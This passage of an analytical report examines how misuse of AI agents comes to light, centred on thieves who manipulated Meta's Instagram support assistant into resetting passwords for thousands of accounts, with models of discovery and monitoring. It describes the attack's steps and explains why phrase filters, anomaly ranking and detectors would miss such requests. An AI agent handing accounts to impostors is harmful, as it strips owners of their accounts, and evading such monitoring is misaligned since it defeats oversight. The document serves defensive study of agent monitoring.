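Meta must have recognised the problem within two hours, but it is unclear from either account whether the alert came from an automated alarm, the employee who had made the change or a colleague who saw data they shouldn't have. The public learned of the incident because The Information reported it, and Meta's fame probably helped it become public. A company can therefore find and end a failure without any outside victim complaining, and the failure can still become public.

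Meta ended this exposure in about two hours but took at least 44 days to discover the misuse of its support assistant. The comparison is not quite fair to the assistant's team, because an employee who has just changed who can access a system knows what to undo, whereas the thieves' password resets were mixed in with legitimate ones. Still, it suggests that a company's ability to notice failures can vary greatly from one system to another.

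### Does the kind of failure matter?

Fame seems to matter most when attackers take over consumer accounts. In both the Twitter and Instagram cases, a hijacked account with a large audience made the attack visible to people who had lost nothing. The Instagram evidence is less certain, because Tangermann wrote on 1 June that it was unclear whether the takeovers of famous accounts were connected to the exploit. Tangermann also cites 404 Media's finding that hackers had been offering access to high-profile accounts for small sums. A buyer who wanted to keep such an account would have had little reason to post anything strange on it, so even a famous victim might not have exposed the flaw.

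A victim's fame was much less useful for exposing thefts of business data. Most of Drift's corporate clients could not see that a thief had copied their records, and being a large brand does not in itself help a company notice copying, which leaves the original untouched. The same would have been true of EchoLeak. In the espionage campaign, the most informative evidence was in Anthropic's logs, which the targets could not read.

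These differences suggest that how quickly a failure comes to light depends less on the victim's fame than on whether the person who can see the harm can also see its cause. Lemkin and Yue watched their agents do the damage, and Binance saw its funds leave its own wallets. Instagram users could see only the loss, and Meta did not connect it with its records of the assistant's actions. A famous victim can help link the harm to its cause by making the loss public, but so can a researcher who demonstrates the method or an engineer who compares complaints.

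The explanation fits these cases partly because it was formed after them, so it needs testing on others. The most useful test would be a case in which thieves quietly misused a support agent at an operator as well known as Meta, and all the victims were ordinary people. The victims' fame would look much less important to discovery if the operator's own staff found the misuse within days, and more important if it emerged only years later, perhaps in a lawsuit. None of the nine cases fits this description, and news reports are likely to miss those that do.

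### Which detections become public

Most of the evidence that monitoring works comes from the companies that do the monitoring. Besides its report on espionage, Anthropic published reports on the misuse of its models in August 2025 and September 2026. Malpedia, a catalogue of research on malicious software, gives the September 2026 report 37 labels for groups or campaigns and the espionage report one. Detection by a provider is evidently not rare, but the labels don't show how many of the 37 Anthropic found through its own monitoring and how many through a tip.

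A provider can report only the misuse it has noticed, and it can choose which cases to describe and when. Anthropic published the espionage case about two months after it noticed the activity. Companies have good reasons to withhold some cases, such as an unfinished police investigation or a detection method that attackers could evade if they knew about it. They also have an interest in presenting their monitoring as effective, which gives them less reason to publish a case in which a customer complained for weeks before anybody listened.

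This bias is the opposite of the press's preference for famous victims. Adding company reports to a collection of news stories would make prominent victims look less important, but how much less would depend on how many reports the companies chose to release, so the two biases would cancel out only by luck.

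## Why can one prominent victim raise an alarm that thousands of ordinary victims do not?

Nearly everyone who lost an Instagram account through Meta's support assistant was an ordinary victim. Many of them probably realised within days that something was wrong, but Meta did not find the flaw for at least six weeks. A loss works as a warning only if news of it reaches an engineer who can read the assistant's logs. An ordinary complaint can get stuck at several points before that, and fame helps more at some of these points than at others.

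### How an ordinary complaint gets lost

Owners first have to notice the theft, which may take weeks if they rarely open the app. Even then, they can't tell that the support assistant was responsible, as the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong found. A reused password or a phishing email could cause much the same symptoms, and owners who blame their own carelessness have no reason to report a fault in Meta's systems.

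Meta's explanation was not much more specific. *Notice of security incident* (Meta, 2026), a message to affected users dated 12 June, attributes the incident to "a bug in our account recovery system" and does not mention AI. Somebody who lost an account on 17 April and relied on this message would have waited 56 days to learn that the fault was Meta's, and would still not have known that an AI agent was involved.

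Owners who do suspect a wider problem need to tell a person, but these victims had to report a failure of Meta's automated support to automated support. One user quoted in CPO Magazine's *Hackers Hijacked Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI Support Chatbot* got four broken links in a row from Meta's support AI and complained that "one AI stole it and another can't fix it". According to The Decoder, formal disputes over stolen accounts go to a manual review at Meta. But Krebs on Security quotes a security blog's estimate that recovering a valuable account can take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. At that speed, a complaint from late April might not have reached an employee until well into May.

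Automation may still have helped victims of other kinds of theft. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its support agents increased the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in 2025. If that is accurate, an ordinary victim's chance of getting an account back improved. But these recoveries would not have made a new flaw easier to find, because a complaint usually ends once the account is recovered.

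Ordinary users had trouble reaching Meta long before the assistant existed. In March 2024, 41 US attorneys general wrote to the company about stolen Facebook and Instagram accounts. Their letter, *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2024), quotes victims' complaints. One person learned of the theft from a LinkedIn message and found that Facebook's online help led only to "dead-ends". Another submitted the required form with proof of identity and heard nothing. A third victim's friends reported the hijacked profile as fake, and Facebook replied that the profile did not break its rules. In two cases, Meta disabled the account because of the thief's posts or adverts. Such a victim may have to appeal against the suspension, and the appeal could go to a different queue from the reports of theft.

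The complaint counts are stronger evidence than these examples, which the attorneys general chose to support a demand and which mostly concern Facebook. New York's office received 73 complaints about takeovers on Meta's platforms in 2019 and 783 in 2023, then 128 in January 2024 alone. Between 2022 and 2023, complaints rose by 740% in Vermont and 330% in North Carolina. Part of the increase may have come from people learning that they could complain to the state. The attorneys general also noted that the rise began around the time Meta laid off about 11,000 employees, but admitted that they could not be certain of a connection.

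Because so many accounts are stolen, a complaint about a theft by a new method looks routine. A support worker can close the ticket by restoring the account. To find the cause, somebody would have to compare the ticket with others and with the assistant's logs. Software could do some of this, but only if the operator has set it up to look for a common cause.

The attorneys general compared complaints across many states and found a trend. But they could not have found a technical fault this way, because they had no access to Meta's logs and had to ask the company for the suspected causes. Their counts would also be a poor way to detect something like the Instagram flaw. If New Yorkers lost accounts because of the assistant at the same rate as people in Maine and Nebraska, about 400 lost them in six weeks. If one in 20 of those people complained to the attorney general, the office would have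 received 20 complaints on top of the roughly 180 it could expect in that time at the January 2024 rate.

### The family that reported the FaceTime bug

Victims who understand a fault are better placed to raise an alarm than the Instagram users were, but they may still fail. On 20 January 2019, Grant Thompson, a 14-year-old in Arizona, discovered a fault in Group FaceTime, Apple's feature for group video calls, while setting up a game of *Fortnite* with friends. The fault let a caller listen through someone's phone before that person had answered.

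The family could describe the bug exactly and show how to reproduce it. According to Business Insider, Grant's mother, Michele Thompson, posted about it on social media, phoned and faxed Apple, and spoke to a support representative on Tuesday. Apple's security team received a description and a video on Friday. iPhone in Canada's *Arizona Teenager and Mom Tried to Warn Apple of FaceTime Bug* adds that the Thompsons found out that reporting a bug required a developer account, which is meant for people who write apps.

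Apple disabled Group FaceTime on Monday 28 January, after word of the bug spread on social media. Associated Press' *14-year-old's FaceTime bug discovery could rattle Apple* (2019) links the decision to a technology blog's report, which led many people to try the bug. Fortune (2019) dates the shutdown to Tuesday and counts nine days between Grant's discovery and Apple's first comment. Apple released a fix on 7 February. *Apple iOS Update Fixes Group FaceTime Privacy Bug* (Newcomb, 2019) reports that Apple paid the family a reward and contributed to Grant's education.

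The case shows that an accurate report from an ordinary family can take days to get through, even when it includes a demonstration. It is weaker evidence that Apple would have kept ignoring the family. The security team had received the video only three days before the shutdown, with a weekend in between, and Apple refused to tell the Associated Press when it had learned of the problem. Engineers may already have been working on a fix when the blog's report appeared.

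Once strangers could reproduce the bug, Apple had an urgent reason to act, regardless of who had found it or whether any victim was famous.

### What changes when the victim is well known

The takeover of a well-known account can come to light even if its owner notices nothing. Isaac and Tan describe how the Obama White House account, silent since 2017, began deriding President Trump and declaring that the White House was "under Shiite control". Followers didn't need to know anything about passwords or support tools to see that something was wrong, because any new post would have been surprising and this one was absurd. An ordinary victim's friends may also notice strange posts, as the complaints to the attorneys general show, but they have to use the same reporting forms as the victim.

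Well-known victims can also collect information from others. After Wong posted publicly about the theft, people with valuable accounts or usernames got in touch to describe the same kind of attempt, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to Instagram Accounts*. Wong was in effect comparing similar cases, which the support desk had failed to do. It is unclear whether any of this information reached Meta before it disabled the recovery tool.

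Press coverage puts pressure on the company to respond, because a journalist who asks for comment will publish whether or not it answers. All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password* reports Wong's complaint that Meta told users nothing directly until the story reached the press, and then only replied to posts on X. The coverage also came at an awkward time for Meta. Isaac and Tan report that in early June the company introduced a customer service agent for other businesses. A public failure of Meta's own support agent could have put those businesses off.

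That pressure had a limited effect. According to internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, Meta agreed to "leave all products on" and pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password. Publicity may have helped to get the security hole fixed, but Meta made no major changes to its AI plans.

Good contacts can even delay discovery. If a celebrity's manager phones a contact at the operator and gets the account back in ten minutes, both may consider the matter closed. An ordinary victim who can't get help has more reason to complain in public, where other victims may see it. TechRound's *Hackers Tricked Instagram's AI To Leak Your Log In Details* notes that Wong regained access within minutes. Wong's case became useful to others mainly because Wong kept talking about it afterwards.

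### Priority review at Meta

Meta has formally given selected users better treatment for years through a programme called cross-check, although it deals with posts rather than stolen accounts. Some posts get extra human review before Meta removes them. Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) says the purpose is to prevent "over-enforcement", meaning mistaken action against posts that break no rules. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million errors a day.

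In December 2022, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published its findings on cross-check, Meta's programme for giving extra review to posts by listed users. When one of these users posted something that appeared to break the rules, Meta left it up until reviewers had considered it, which took more than five days on average. These reviewers could consider context and apply exceptions, while ordinary users' posts were much less likely to reach reviewers with those powers. Meta had clear criteria for listing business partners and government leaders, but it was less clear how journalists and civil society groups could get listed. The Board concluded that the programme appeared to serve business concerns more directly than human rights. It also found that Meta had not tracked whether cross-check made decisions more accurate.

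These findings show that Meta was willing to reserve its best reviewers for important users. That makes it more plausible that important victims of account theft also get faster help, but doesn't prove it. Cross-check could even slow the response to a hijacking, because forbidden images posted by a thief on a listed account might stay up longer. Fortra reports that hackers put nude photos on the retailer Sephora's account, but outsiders cannot check whether it was listed because Meta does not disclose which accounts are.

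In response to the Board's 32 recommendations, Meta promised to clear the backlog of reviews and to avoid delaying all action on potentially severe violations while they await review. It agreed in part to separate users listed for business reasons from those listed for human rights reasons. It refused to let users apply for a place or to mark listed accounts publicly, arguing that marking them would make them targets for attackers. The part of the programme that works from lists of users continues under the name "Secondary Sensitive Entity Review", adopted in April 2024, so a user's standing can still affect how Meta reviews a post. None of these changes concerns complaints about stolen accounts.

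### Thieves who hide and hackers who want an audience

The attacker's motive affects both who becomes a victim and how visible the theft is. Thieves who planned to resell usernames had reason to stay quiet. TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026) describes stolen usernames that were common first names or country names. Most people who registered such a name early are not famous, so the press has little reason to write about these thieves' victims.

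Internal documents seen by Isaac and Tan list about 34,000 affected accounts. Hackers breached 20,000 of these and took the usernames of more than 3,500, or roughly one breached account in six. In the other breaches, the hackers may have wanted private messages or an audience, or may not yet have changed the username.

Resellers have to advertise, so anyone watching the right channels could have seen that an unusual number of short usernames were for sale. 404 Media quotes a message from a Telegram buyer who asked for usernames and prices and promised to buy "the ones I like". If the thieves were already advertising in April, their posts would have been a warning weeks before any famous account changed hands.

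Hackers who deface an account want people to notice. On the account of a senior Space Force official, hackers posted messages comparing the war in Iran with the American war in Vietnam. Such messages achieve little on an account with 50 followers, so these hackers choose famous victims and make the theft as obvious as they can. As a result, thefts from famous victims tend to be easy to notice.

A famous victim might reveal much less if the attacker wanted to stay hidden. Isaac and Tan note that hackers have long sold large accounts to cryptocurrency promoters and political operatives, who also want to be seen. But a spy who took over a politician's account to read the messages would post nothing. The politician might blame a mistyped password, get back in through a contact and never learn how they had lost access.

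### A model of who triggers discovery

A simple calculation shows how a few prominent victims could matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. None of its inputs is a measurement. Suppose that 20,000 ordinary victims in a row have an even chance of triggering nothing. If *q* is the probability that any one of them triggers discovery, then:

(1 − *q*)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.5

This gives *q* ≈ 0.000035, or about 1 in 29,000. Several fairly ordinary obstacles can together produce a probability this small. If half of the victims notice in time, a fifth of those get a complaint to an employee, one complaint in 25 contains a clue pointing to the assistant, and one clue in 100 reaches an engineer who checks it, the overall probability is 0.00004.

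Now suppose that 1 victim in 1,000 is prominent and that each prominent victim triggers discovery with probability 0.5. For each new victim, there are two ways in which discovery can happen:

- through a prominent victim: 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005
- through an ordinary victim: 0.999 × 0.000035 ≈ 0.000035

The total chance that any one victim leads to discovery is 0.000535, and prominent victims account for about 93% of it. Discovery therefore takes about 1,900 victims on average (1 / 0.000535). A prominent victim is about 14,000 times as likely to lead to discovery as an ordinary one.

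Meta's total of 20,225 people is more than ten times that average. Under these assumptions, the chance that so many thefts would go undiscovered is about 1 in 50,000, so something in the model must be wrong for Instagram.

The total number of victims may be a misleading measure of how long the flaw stayed hidden. Thousands of people may have lost accounts in the final hours before news of the problem reached the right engineer. If nine in ten takeovers happened on the last weekend of May, only about 2,000 came before it. The model gives a 34% chance that 2,000 victims would raise no alarm, so that outcome would not be surprising. If half the takeovers came before the weekend, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Daily figures from Meta would therefore test the model.

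The model also treats thieves as picking accounts at random, but resellers looking for short names may have taken almost no famous accounts until the defacements began. In that case, there would have been a 70% chance that 10,000 ordinary victims did not lead to discovery, and the first few prominent ones would then probably have led to it within a day or two. This fits the known dates well, and all the famous victims named in news reports seem to have lost their accounts around that weekend. But an earlier famous victim who quietly got an account back would not appear in those reports.

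Third, the probabilities may be wrong. The table shows the effect of changing one probability at a time, assuming in every case that 1 in 1,000 victims is prominent.

| Chance that a prominent victim triggers discovery | Chance that an ordinary victim does | Discoveries through prominent victims | Average number of victims before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000035 | 93% | 1,900 |
| 0.05 | 0.000035 | 59% | 11,800 |
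| 0.015 | 0.000035 | 30% | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 50% | 1,000 |

If the Instagram case was typical and prominent victims were spread evenly over the six weeks, the third row fits the Instagram total, and prominent victims would cause fewer than a third of discoveries. The 93% figure is consistent with the Instagram case only if the prominent victims were attacked late or most of the thefts happened in the final rush.

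The last row shows that a small improvement by the operator would make ordinary victims matter as much as prominent ones. If 6% of victims complained, only one complaint in 120 would need to lead to discovery.

### Are the victims independent?

The calculation treats each victim as an independent chance of discovery. If somebody counts complaints, however, discovery depends on whether the total is unusually high. Suppose a support desk normally receives 5,000 complaints of account theft a week. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 70. If thieves used the assistant to take 240 accounts a day and 6% of the owners complained, the desk would get about 100 extra complaints a week, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary busy week.

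The same complaint rate would have produced about 600 extra complaints on the final weekend if half of all takeovers happened then, and about 1,100 if nine in ten did. Anyone tracking the total would have noticed the increase. Ordinary victims could then trigger discovery together, even though each alone had almost no effect.

Independence can also fail so completely that extra victims don't make discovery more likely. If a support desk closes every complaint about a stolen account as routine, the thousandth complaint fails for the same reason as the first. Suppose half of all operators have such a desk, while at the other half each ordinary victim triggers discovery with probability 0.001. At an operator chosen at random, there is then about an even chance that 20,000 ordinary victims trigger nothing, because at half of the operators no ordinary victim ever triggers discovery. At the other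 half, discovery takes about 1,000 victims on average.

With the same prominent victims as before, those victims would cause a third of discoveries at the operators that listen and all of them at the rest. Overall, they would cause about two-thirds of discoveries, rather than 93%. That average would be of little use to any particular operator, which needs to know whether its own complaints get through.

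Prominent victims' chances of raising an alarm are also correlated. Hackers defaced several well-known accounts within about two days, and journalists covered them together. If news of one defacement failed to reach the right person at Meta, news of the next might have failed for the same reason, so five prominent victims in one weekend are less likely to alert the company than five attacked at separate times.

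### Did the published instructions lead to the discovery?

The main rival explanation is that Meta found the flaw through the published instructions, which spread at almost the same time as the defacements. All About Cookies reports that attackers had been trading step-by-step instructions in private Telegram channels for the whole six weeks. If so, Meta did not find the flaw while the instructions were private, but did within about a day of their spreading more widely. *Instagram accounts hacked using Meta AI*, a TechCrunch report, describes a video on X that showed every step, which any Meta employee with an X account could have seen.

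Newcomers to the method also got help choosing targets. 404 Media found that someone had shared a list of usernames and their owners' cities in a Telegram channel, saying the accounts might be vulnerable. Anyone using the list no longer had to find accounts themselves or work out which location to imitate with a VPN, which may help explain that weekend's surge in takeovers.

Two older cases suggest that either the published instructions or the famous victims could have been enough to raise the alarm about Meta in 2026, though neither case was quite like Meta's. Apple disabled Group FaceTime after a method of exploiting it became public, with no famous victim. Twitter's attackers in 2020 published no instructions but revealed themselves by using famous accounts.

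If prominent victims and public instructions were both likely to alert Meta, asking which one caused the discovery may be less useful than asking what would have happened without each. Suppose five prominent victims each had a 50% chance of alerting Meta and the public instructions had a 90% chance, all independent. The overall chance of discovery would have been 99.7%. It would still have been 97% without the instructions and 90% without the prominent victims, so discovery was likely even if one of the two had been missing.

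Without either, Meta would have had to rely on ordinary complaints. At the model's original rate, thieves would have had an even chance of taking another 20,000 accounts before anyone noticed. Taking that many would have lasted nearly three months at 240 accounts a day, or more than a year at 50 a day.

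## Why can monitoring miss misuse that an agent carries out with valid permissions?

When Meta wrote to state officials in June, it could count the accounts whose passwords were reset through the support tool, so it must have kept some record of each reset. Yet it did not shut the tool down for six weeks. A likely reason is that the thefts looked like the work Meta had built the assistant to do.

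### What security software looks for

Most security monitoring looks for signs that an intruder has broken into a company's systems. Some tools raise an alarm when a program on a laptop or server behaves like malware. Others flag an employee's login from an unfamiliar country or an unusual flow of data out of the network. These signs fit the break-ins that companies usually face. Mandiant reports that in 2025 intruders most often got in by exploiting software flaws (32%), and next most often by tricking employees over the phone (11%). Of the malware families it observed, 36% were backdoors, which let an intruder return.

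The Instagram thefts involved no phishing link, malware or hijacked phone number, as The Next Web points out. The thief typed into Meta's public chat window and the assistant used its own tools, so a search for stolen employee passwords would have found nothing. The assistant was also doing its job when it changed the contact information, since Meta's *Customer support* page lists this among its functions.

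Even the wording of the attack contained few signs of misuse. Willison (2026) quotes a message in which the attacker supplied a username and a new email address, promised to send the code and said thank you. A filter that searches for phrases such as "ignore your instructions" would have let this message through, and an honest account owner might have written much the same thing.

Companies have a similar problem with spies who stay in a network for a year or more. According to Mandiant, these intruders often use legitimate credentials and built-in tools, so their activity blends in with administrators' work. Mandiant recommends looking for "outliers in authorized behavior" with methods such as stack ranking, in which an analyst counts how often each action occurs and examines the rarest. This could expose a spy who uses an administrator's login to copy an entire mail server, because administrators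 seldom do that.

Ranking works less well for a support agent, because password resets may be among its most common actions. The analyst would have to rank something more specific, such as the number of accounts reset through each email address. That ranking would expose a thief who used one address for 50 accounts, but not one who created a new address for each account.

### A password reset, field by field

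The table shows what a detailed log of one reset might contain. Meta has not published its log format, so the entries are a reconstruction based on its letter to Nebraska and Krebs on Security's description of the hackers' video.

| Log entry | Owner | Impostor | Would it differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username | The owner's | The owner's | No |
| Agent's login and tool | Support assistant, password reset | Support assistant, password reset | No |
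| Request | Asks for help getting in | Asks for help getting in | No |
| Location | Usually near home | Near the owner's home, through a VPN | Rarely |
| Device | The usual one or a new phone | One the owner has never used | Only if the owner still has the usual device |
| Email address given | The registered one or a new one | A new one | Only if the owner still uses the registered address |
| Date the account gained that address | Often years ago | Minutes ago, or never | Only if the owner still uses the registered address |
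| One-time code | Correct | Correct | No |
| Outcome | Password changed | Password changed | No |
| Following days | Normal use | Perhaps a new username, strange posts or a sale | Often, but only after the theft |

Half of the entries are identical. The device and the email address are the most useful for telling a thief from an owner who has only forgotten a password. But an owner who has a new phone and no longer uses the old email address looks the same as a thief on both, and such owners are among those who most need help with account recovery. Meta had the same difficulty telling thieves from owners when it counted the victims.

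Whether the email entries match also depends on when somebody compares them. In the hackers' video, the assistant linked the new address before the reset, and *AI Security Incident Case*, an analysis by the security company NSFOCUS, gives the same order. A monitoring program that compared the addresses after the new one was linked would find a match, because the attacker's address would now be the registered one.

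In Meta's version, the system sent the link to an unregistered address, so the mismatch with the registered address would be visible later. A dated log of every address change would help in either version, but an operator that stored only the current address could lose the evidence.

### When a theft counts as good service

Companies also track figures on how well an agent does its job, and a theft can improve them. Intercom, a customer service software company, charges businesses $0.99 for each "resolution" by its support agent, Fin. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a resolution counts when the customer confirms that Fin's answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. A thief who has just taken over an account would probably do one or the other.

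Intercom removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. But the real owner of a stolen account took no part in that conversation and would have to start a new one, so the thief's conversation would still count as resolved. This is an inference from the billing rules, and there is no public evidence that anyone has stolen an account through Fin.

The measures that Meta published have a similar gap. In its March launch post, Meta said that the assistant typically responded in under five seconds and that most people who gave feedback reported a positive experience. But after a takeover, the thief is the person able to rate the conversation.

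Meta's claim of a 30% improvement in recovering hacked accounts is also hard to interpret. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) describes it as a rise in the "relative success rate", which could mean from 30% to 40% or from 60% to 80%. The post gives no figure for recoveries that handed an account to the wrong person. Meta may track such errors internally, but it hasn't said whether it counted before 31 May the takeovers as successful recoveries.

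The error could easily go unnoticed. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 recovery requests a day and resolves 80% of the genuine ones. If 460 requests come from thieves and all 460 succeed, the overall resolution rate rises to 80.9%, which a manager would see as a slight improvement. If some victims then use the assistant to get their accounts back, each of those thefts produces two successful recoveries, although the owner is no better off than before the theft.

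*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, documents more general worries about such measures. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with government and outside experts. Participants raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target, and the "streetlight effect", in which people search where data are easiest to get. Resolution rates are easy to collect because every conversation ends somehow, but an operator usually needs evidence from outside the conversation to learn whether the right person got the account.

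### Why alarms are least reliable when an attack begins

An operator could build a detector that estimates from all the log entries together whether the requester is an impostor. Some of its alarms would be *false positives*, which are alarms raised by legitimate actions. Suppose the operator handles 10,000 account recoveries a day, and the detector catches 90% of hijacks but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate recoveries.

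At 460 hijacks a day, roughly Meta's average if thieves took every account it counted, the detector flags 414 hijacks. It also flags 1% of the other 9,540 recoveries, or about 95. The share of alarms that are real is:

414 / (414 + 95) ≈ 81%

At 5 hijacks a day, the detector flags 4.5 on average, along with about 100 legitimate recoveries:

4.5 / (4.5 + 100) ≈ 4%

The last column in the table shows what happens if the detector wrongly flags 5% of legitimate recoveries instead of 1%. The higher rate may be more realistic, because people who need help with recovery often have new phones or new addresses.

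| Hijacks a day | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Share if 5% of legitimate recoveries raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 414 | 95 | 81% | 46% |
| 240 | 216 | 98 | 69% | 31% |
| 50 | 45 | 100 | 31% | 8% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 100 | 4% | 1% |

The detector is equally good at recognising a hijack in every row, and the alarms become less reliable only because hijacks are rarer. All the inputs except the 460 are invented, and Meta has not published how many recoveries its assistant handled.

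An attack is likely to start small, while only a few thieves know the method. At 5 hijacks a day, an analyst who investigated 20 alarms at random would have about a 41% chance of finding no hijacks. Each investigation could be slow because the analyst might have to ask the owner who made the request. If each took 15 minutes, investigating all of the day's roughly 104 alarms would take 26 hours. Staff who keep finding honest customers may start to give these alarms less attention and could then react slowly when the attack grows.

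The operator could avoid the investigations by automatically blocking every flagged request. This would stop about four thefts for each owner blocked if there were 460 hijacks a day, but at 5 a day it would block 22 owners for each theft stopped. An operator that adjusts its detector during a quiet period therefore has good reason to make it less sensitive, which also makes the start of an attack harder to detect.

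Counting alarms takes less work than investigating them. With no hijacks, the detector would raise about 100 alarms a day, typically varying by about 10 either way due to chance. At 50 hijacks a day, the total would jump to about 145, and the operator could notice on the first day. At 5 a day, it would rise by only four or five. Even if the normal level never changed, the accumulated excess would take about 45 days to reach three times the typical variation due to chance. The similarity to Meta's 44 days is a coincidence. In practice, holidays and new features would also shift the normal level.

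The operator also may not know how accurate its detector is, because measuring the share of hijacks it catches requires finding the ones it missed. Rao and colleagues describe the lack of reliable reference data as a barrier to monitoring, and cite research showing that correct labels are often late, expensive or unavailable once a system is in use. An operator might measure a 90% catch rate on old phishing cases before thieves start using an agent and a VPN. If the detector caught just 30% of these new hijacks, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real at 5 hijacks a day.

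### How well do companies log and watch their agents?

Detecting misuse also requires good records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information available by the end of 2025 on 30 prominent agents. Ten provided detailed traces of their actions, and another six showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. For many business agents, it was unclear whether customers could monitor individual runs.

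These figures describe what developers document publicly, so a developer may keep better logs than the index shows. Only four of the 30 companies commented substantively when the researchers asked them to check the entries. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field and those available only inside a company, so it is better evidence about the tools that businesses can buy than about a specialised assistant like Meta's.

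A business that buys an agent may see only part of what happens. In an example from Staufer and colleagues, a customer sets up one of HubSpot's Breeze agents but can't inspect how the underlying model behaves, while HubSpot can't anticipate every way customers will use the agent. If the agent changes a record for the wrong person, the evidence may be divided between the two companies.

Evidence can also be scattered within one company. For a password reset, the conversation might be in the support system, the registered email address in the account database and the thief's later login in a security system. A support team that saw only the conversation would find a polite request and a satisfied user. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring AI systems. It is not publicly known whether Meta's records were divided this way.

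Better records would not settle every case. Rao and colleagues note that Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to study how people use its models, cannot definitively determine the intention behind a request. Workshop participants also worried that monitoring could invade users' privacy, and one said it was unclear what the plan was once somebody detected an anomaly. These remarks are expert opinions from workshops held in April and May 2025, so they can't show how common each problem is today.

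IBM's 2026 study has newer figures, but they cover access controls (limits on who or what can use a system) rather than logging. Of the organisations that had a breach of an AI model or application, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. This is less striking given that only 40% of all the organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures refer to the same controls, 60% of organisations overall lacked them.

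The two figures still suggest a large difference. About 120 of the 602 organisations had an AI-related breach, and about 110 of those lacked the controls. In the whole sample, about 360 lacked them and 240 had them. So roughly 31% of the organisations without controls had an AI-related breach, compared with 4% of those with them. This doesn't prove that the controls prevented breaches, because some organisations may have judged their controls inadequate only after an attack, and those with good access controls probably take other precautions too.

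IBM also found that fewer than half of the organisations were actively securing "non-human identities", the logins that belong to software such as agents. This bears more directly on monitoring, because a company that doesn't know which logins its agents use will struggle to separate their actions from everything else in its logs.

Government bodies had recognised the general problem before Meta found its flaw. On 1 May 2026, two weeks after the breach began, by Meta's account, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in four other countries published guidance on AI agents. In its announcement, CISA (2026) named "accountability gaps" and the risk that agents gain excessive privileges.

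In February, NIST proposed a project on agents' identities and permissions in a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would study how to trace an agent's action to the agent's login and then to the person who delegated the permission. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November talk on NIST's next steps.

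That kind of tracing would help a company find out which agent made a change and who gave it permission to do so. In the Instagram case, it would lead from the password reset to the support assistant and then to somebody at Meta, but it would not show whether the person in the chat owned the account.

### Was it simply a missing check?

Much of this difficulty may not apply to Instagram. A detector has to guess who is typing, but Meta only needed to check whether the email address receiving the reset link matched the one registered to the account. The assistant had permission to start a reset, but sending a link to an unregistered address broke Meta's own rule whoever received it, so an alarm for that error would not have had to distinguish owners from thieves.

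Ordinary testing could also have found the flaw before anyone exploited it. A tester could register an account with one email address, ask the assistant to send the reset link to another and see whether it arrived. This takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of language models. Willison concludes that companies should not connect a support bot in a way that allows "one-shot account takeovers". Meta promised to review similar recovery processes across its platforms, which suggests it thought ordinary code elsewhere might have the same fault.

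Meta has not said what tests it ran, and reasonable tests could have missed the bug. The fault was in a separate code path, so a test of the main path might have produced the right result. If an update after the March launch introduced the fault, earlier tests could not have found it. A language model can also respond differently to the same request, so a tester who tried only once might have seen a refusal by chance. Still, the check was basic enough that Meta should have tested it repeatedly and on every path.

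The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026) that Meta has probably blocked this tactic but that nobody can block the whole class of such tactics, because chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this use. NSFOCUS likewise blames Meta for letting the agent both make the change and decide who was entitled to it. Meta says that another component was responsible for that decision. Meta's letter is better evidence of how the system worked, since NSFOCUS cites only 404 Media and Willison, but Meta has an interest in blaming an ordinary bug rather than its AI.

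Schneier's argument is more persuasive for decisions that have no exact rule. Suppose the energy supplier from the earlier example lets its agent give customers up to $50 in compensation for poor service. The supplier's records might expose a customer who invents a power cut, but they might not expose one who invents a rude phone call with an engineer. Comparing two fields would not show which complaints are true, and no test before launch could cover every convincing story. The supplier would have to look for suspicious patterns among thousands of permitted payments, and most of its early alarms might concern customers who were telling the truth.

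## What would it take to find agent misuse early?

Meta could have caught the Instagram thefts by comparing two email addresses. But an operator can't know in advance which check it will get wrong, so it needs several ways to notice a theft, including some that don't depend on guessing the thief's method.

The calculations below assume an operator that handles 10,000 account recoveries a day (an invented figure), of which either 50 or 240 are thefts. Instagram would have averaged 50 thefts a day before the last weekend of May if nine-tenths of the takeovers happened that weekend, or 240 a day if half did.

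### One record for each recovery

The operator must first be able to look up everything that happened in a single account recovery. It can give each request a number when the conversation opens and store that number with the chat, the identity check, the tool call, the email and any later logins. An engineer can then trace a complaint to the email address that received the code, or trace a suspicious address to every account it was used for.

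*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends logging the results of permission checks and of tests on the values in a tool call, so that identity mismatches stand out. It also proposes tracking "rollback latency", which is how long it takes someone to reverse an automated action. For account recovery, this could be the time until someone recovers the same account again with a different address. A forgetful owner might explain one such case, but 50 in a week would be suspicious.

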